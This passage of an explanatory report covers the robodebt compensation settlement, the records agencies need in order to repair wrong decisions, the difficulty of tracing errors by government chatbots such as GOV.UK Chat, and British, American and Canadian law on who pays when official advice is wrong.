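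The new settlement provides up to $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million for legal costs and $60 million for administration. People who repaid an averaged debt can generally take a fixed $1,750 without proving any further loss. Those who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had repaid, can receive $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Some bereaved relatives can also claim. People who received a letter but used their own records to clear up the mismatch get nothing, even if the letter distressed them.

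Unlike the refunds, this money goes only to people who registered. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered, compared with the 433,000 who had unlawful debts. One objector told the court that vulnerable people might not realise they had to register, since the 2021 settlement had not required it. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual payments to start in mid-2028.

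The New Daily reports that the scheme cost the government more than $2.4 billion in total. Ministers had expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years.

### Records that make repair possible

One extra field on each debt, showing whether the income came from payslips or an average, would have saved officials much of this work. An agency that wants to be able to correct its decisions needs these records:

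| Record | Use in a repair |
|---|---|
| The question or the facts entered | Recalculating the case and finding others like it |
| The full answer or decision, with its date | Showing what the agency told the person |
| The evidence and method behind each figure | Separating real earnings from estimates |
| The sources used, with their versions and the as-of date | Finding everyone affected by an outdated page or rule |
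| The versions of the software, model and instructions | Fixing the period of the fault |
| Any later correction, with reasons | Letting the person challenge it and auditors check it |

Services Australia staff recorded how they classified each debt but did not have to record why, so a person who disagreed had little to challenge. The agency should keep records of these decisions for as long as someone can still appeal or suffer a loss from them, which may be much longer than engineers need the records.

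### Why a chatbot's errors are harder to trace

A benefits agency can search its files for refused claims. But if a chatbot wrongly told the widow on the canal boat that she couldn't claim the heating allowance, she probably never applied, so that search won't find her. The only evidence may be the conversation, which the agency may have deleted or be unable to connect to her.

Which? reports that GOV.UK Chat saves a user's conversation history for 90 days and keeps its logs for 12 months, separately from the identities people use to sign in. Suppose a man asks in May 2026 whether he must report some income he earns in the 2026–27 tax year, and is wrongly told no. His return for that year is due by 31 January 2028, about eight months after the log is deleted.

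Agencies have good reasons to delete logs and keep them separate from names. People may ask about an illness, a debt, their immigration status or a violent partner, and a stolen log with names could do them serious harm. Someone unsure whether she has to declare a lodger may also avoid asking if she thinks a fraud investigator could read the question. British data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary.

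An agency can reduce the conflict between protecting users' privacy and correcting the wrong answers they received. The app could show a correction beside a saved answer when the user next opens it, without any official learning who she is. Users could choose to leave an address, which the agency would store separately and use only to send corrections. The agency could also publish the correct rule, the wrong answer and the dates when the chatbot gave it, so that people can recognise their own case.

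To help with claims made years later, the chatbot could offer users a receipt. This would be a file containing the question, the answer, the date and the source versions, digitally signed so the agency can confirm it is genuine. The user would keep the file, so the agency would not need to hold her name. LITRG currently advises people to take screenshots, which are easier to forge and don't show which version of a page the chatbot used.

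### Who pays for a wrong official answer

A person who relies on a wrong answer may owe tax she didn't expect, face a penalty, or lose a payment she could have claimed. Courts and agencies treat these losses differently.

Wrong advice rarely cancels the tax. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, British courts can hold a public body to its statement if going back on it would be an abuse of power. In *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting Agents* (1990), the High Court required the statement to be clear and unqualified, and the taxpayer to have disclosed all the relevant facts. The UK Supreme Court accepted in *R (Davies) v HMRC* (2011) that published guidance could bind the tax authority, but the taxpayers lost because the booklet they relied on did not clearly promise what they claimed. Which? describes HMRC's current approach similarly, and adds that HMRC considers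 whether the advice influenced what the person did and left them worse off. A chatbot's answer would have difficulty passing this test, since GOV.UK Chat tells users to check what it says.

American law is stricter. Estoppel is a rule that stops someone from going back on a statement that another person relied on. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy welder with a disability pension had asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. The office told him the old limit, which Congress had already changed. He earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993. The US Supreme Court ruled that he could not use estoppel to recover the money, because the Constitution permits payments from the Treasury only as Congress has authorised.

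In Canada, legitimate expectation protects promises about procedure, as the Supreme Court of Canada explained in *Canada (Attorney General) v. Mavi* (2011). It might entitle a taxpayer to a promised hearing, but not to pay the wrong amount of tax that an official quoted.

Relief from penalties is easier to get:

- In the UK, a reasonable excuse cancels many penalties for filing or paying late, but Which? thinks a chatbot's error is unlikely to succeed as a reason.
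- In the US, section 6404(f) of the Internal Revenue Code cancels a penalty caused by wrong written advice from an IRS officer or employee. The taxpayer must have asked in writing, given accurate information and relied on the advice reasonably. A chatbot is neither an officer nor an employee, so its answers may not count.
- In Canada, the minister can cancel penalties and interest. The Canada Revenue Agency's guidelines on taxpayer relief include incorrect information from the agency among the possible grounds.

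In the UK, compensation for other losses is largely discretionary. HMRC can reimburse reasonable costs that its mistakes caused, and the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman can recommend a payment but cannot order one. In the US, the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some lawsuits against the government, excludes claims arising from misrepresentation.

In Western Standard's paraphrase, Canada's revenue commissioner, Bob Hamilton, has maintained that his agency is not liable when people lose money by acting on wrong information from its staff. When a member of Parliament asked him at a committee hearing in October 2025 whether the citizen or the agency would pay for the agency's mistake, his quoted reply was "It is a problem". Canadian pensioners have better protection. If someone has lost a benefit because of wrong advice, section 32 of the Old Age Security Act requires the minister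 to take appropriate action to put that person in the position they would otherwise have been in.

A private company can also have less protection than a government. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a bereavement discount. No statute limited the airline's liability. The correct rule was on a linked page, but the tribunal saw no reason he should have to check one part of the website against another. The decision doesn't bind courts.

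### Should the agency or the user bear the risk?

The main argument for making the agency pay is that it can prevent the error and the user usually can't. Suppose repairing a chatbot would cost 50,000 and stop 400 eligible people from each losing a heating allowance of 250, a total of 100,000. If the agency bears none of their loss, it saves both the cost of the repair and the 100,000 in unclaimed allowances by leaving the fault in place. Liability would reverse that incentive. It would also spread the cost of each mistake over all taxpayers, instead of leaving it with a few people who may be poor.

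The strongest objection is that if a wrong answer could create an entitlement, a careless official or a faulty chatbot could spend money that the legislature never approved. Two people with the same income would also owe different amounts of tax if one had received bad advice. An agency afraid of claims might withdraw a chatbot that helps most of its users, or make every answer too vague to be useful. Some people would falsely claim to have relied on an answer.

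These objections are weaker against some remedies than others. If the agency cancels a penalty, the person still pays the same tax as everyone else in her position. Accepting a late claim from someone the agency wrongly turned away gives her only what the legislature had already granted, although the legislature may first have to let the agency waive the deadline. Compensating a person for income she never had a right to is harder to justify, unless she made a decision she can't reverse, such as leaving a job.

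A legislature could therefore require agencies to cancel penalties and interest caused by their own wrong answers, and to treat a late claim as if the person had made it on the day of the wrong answer. The widow would then receive her allowance for the whole winter, if she or the agency still had a record of what the chatbot told her.
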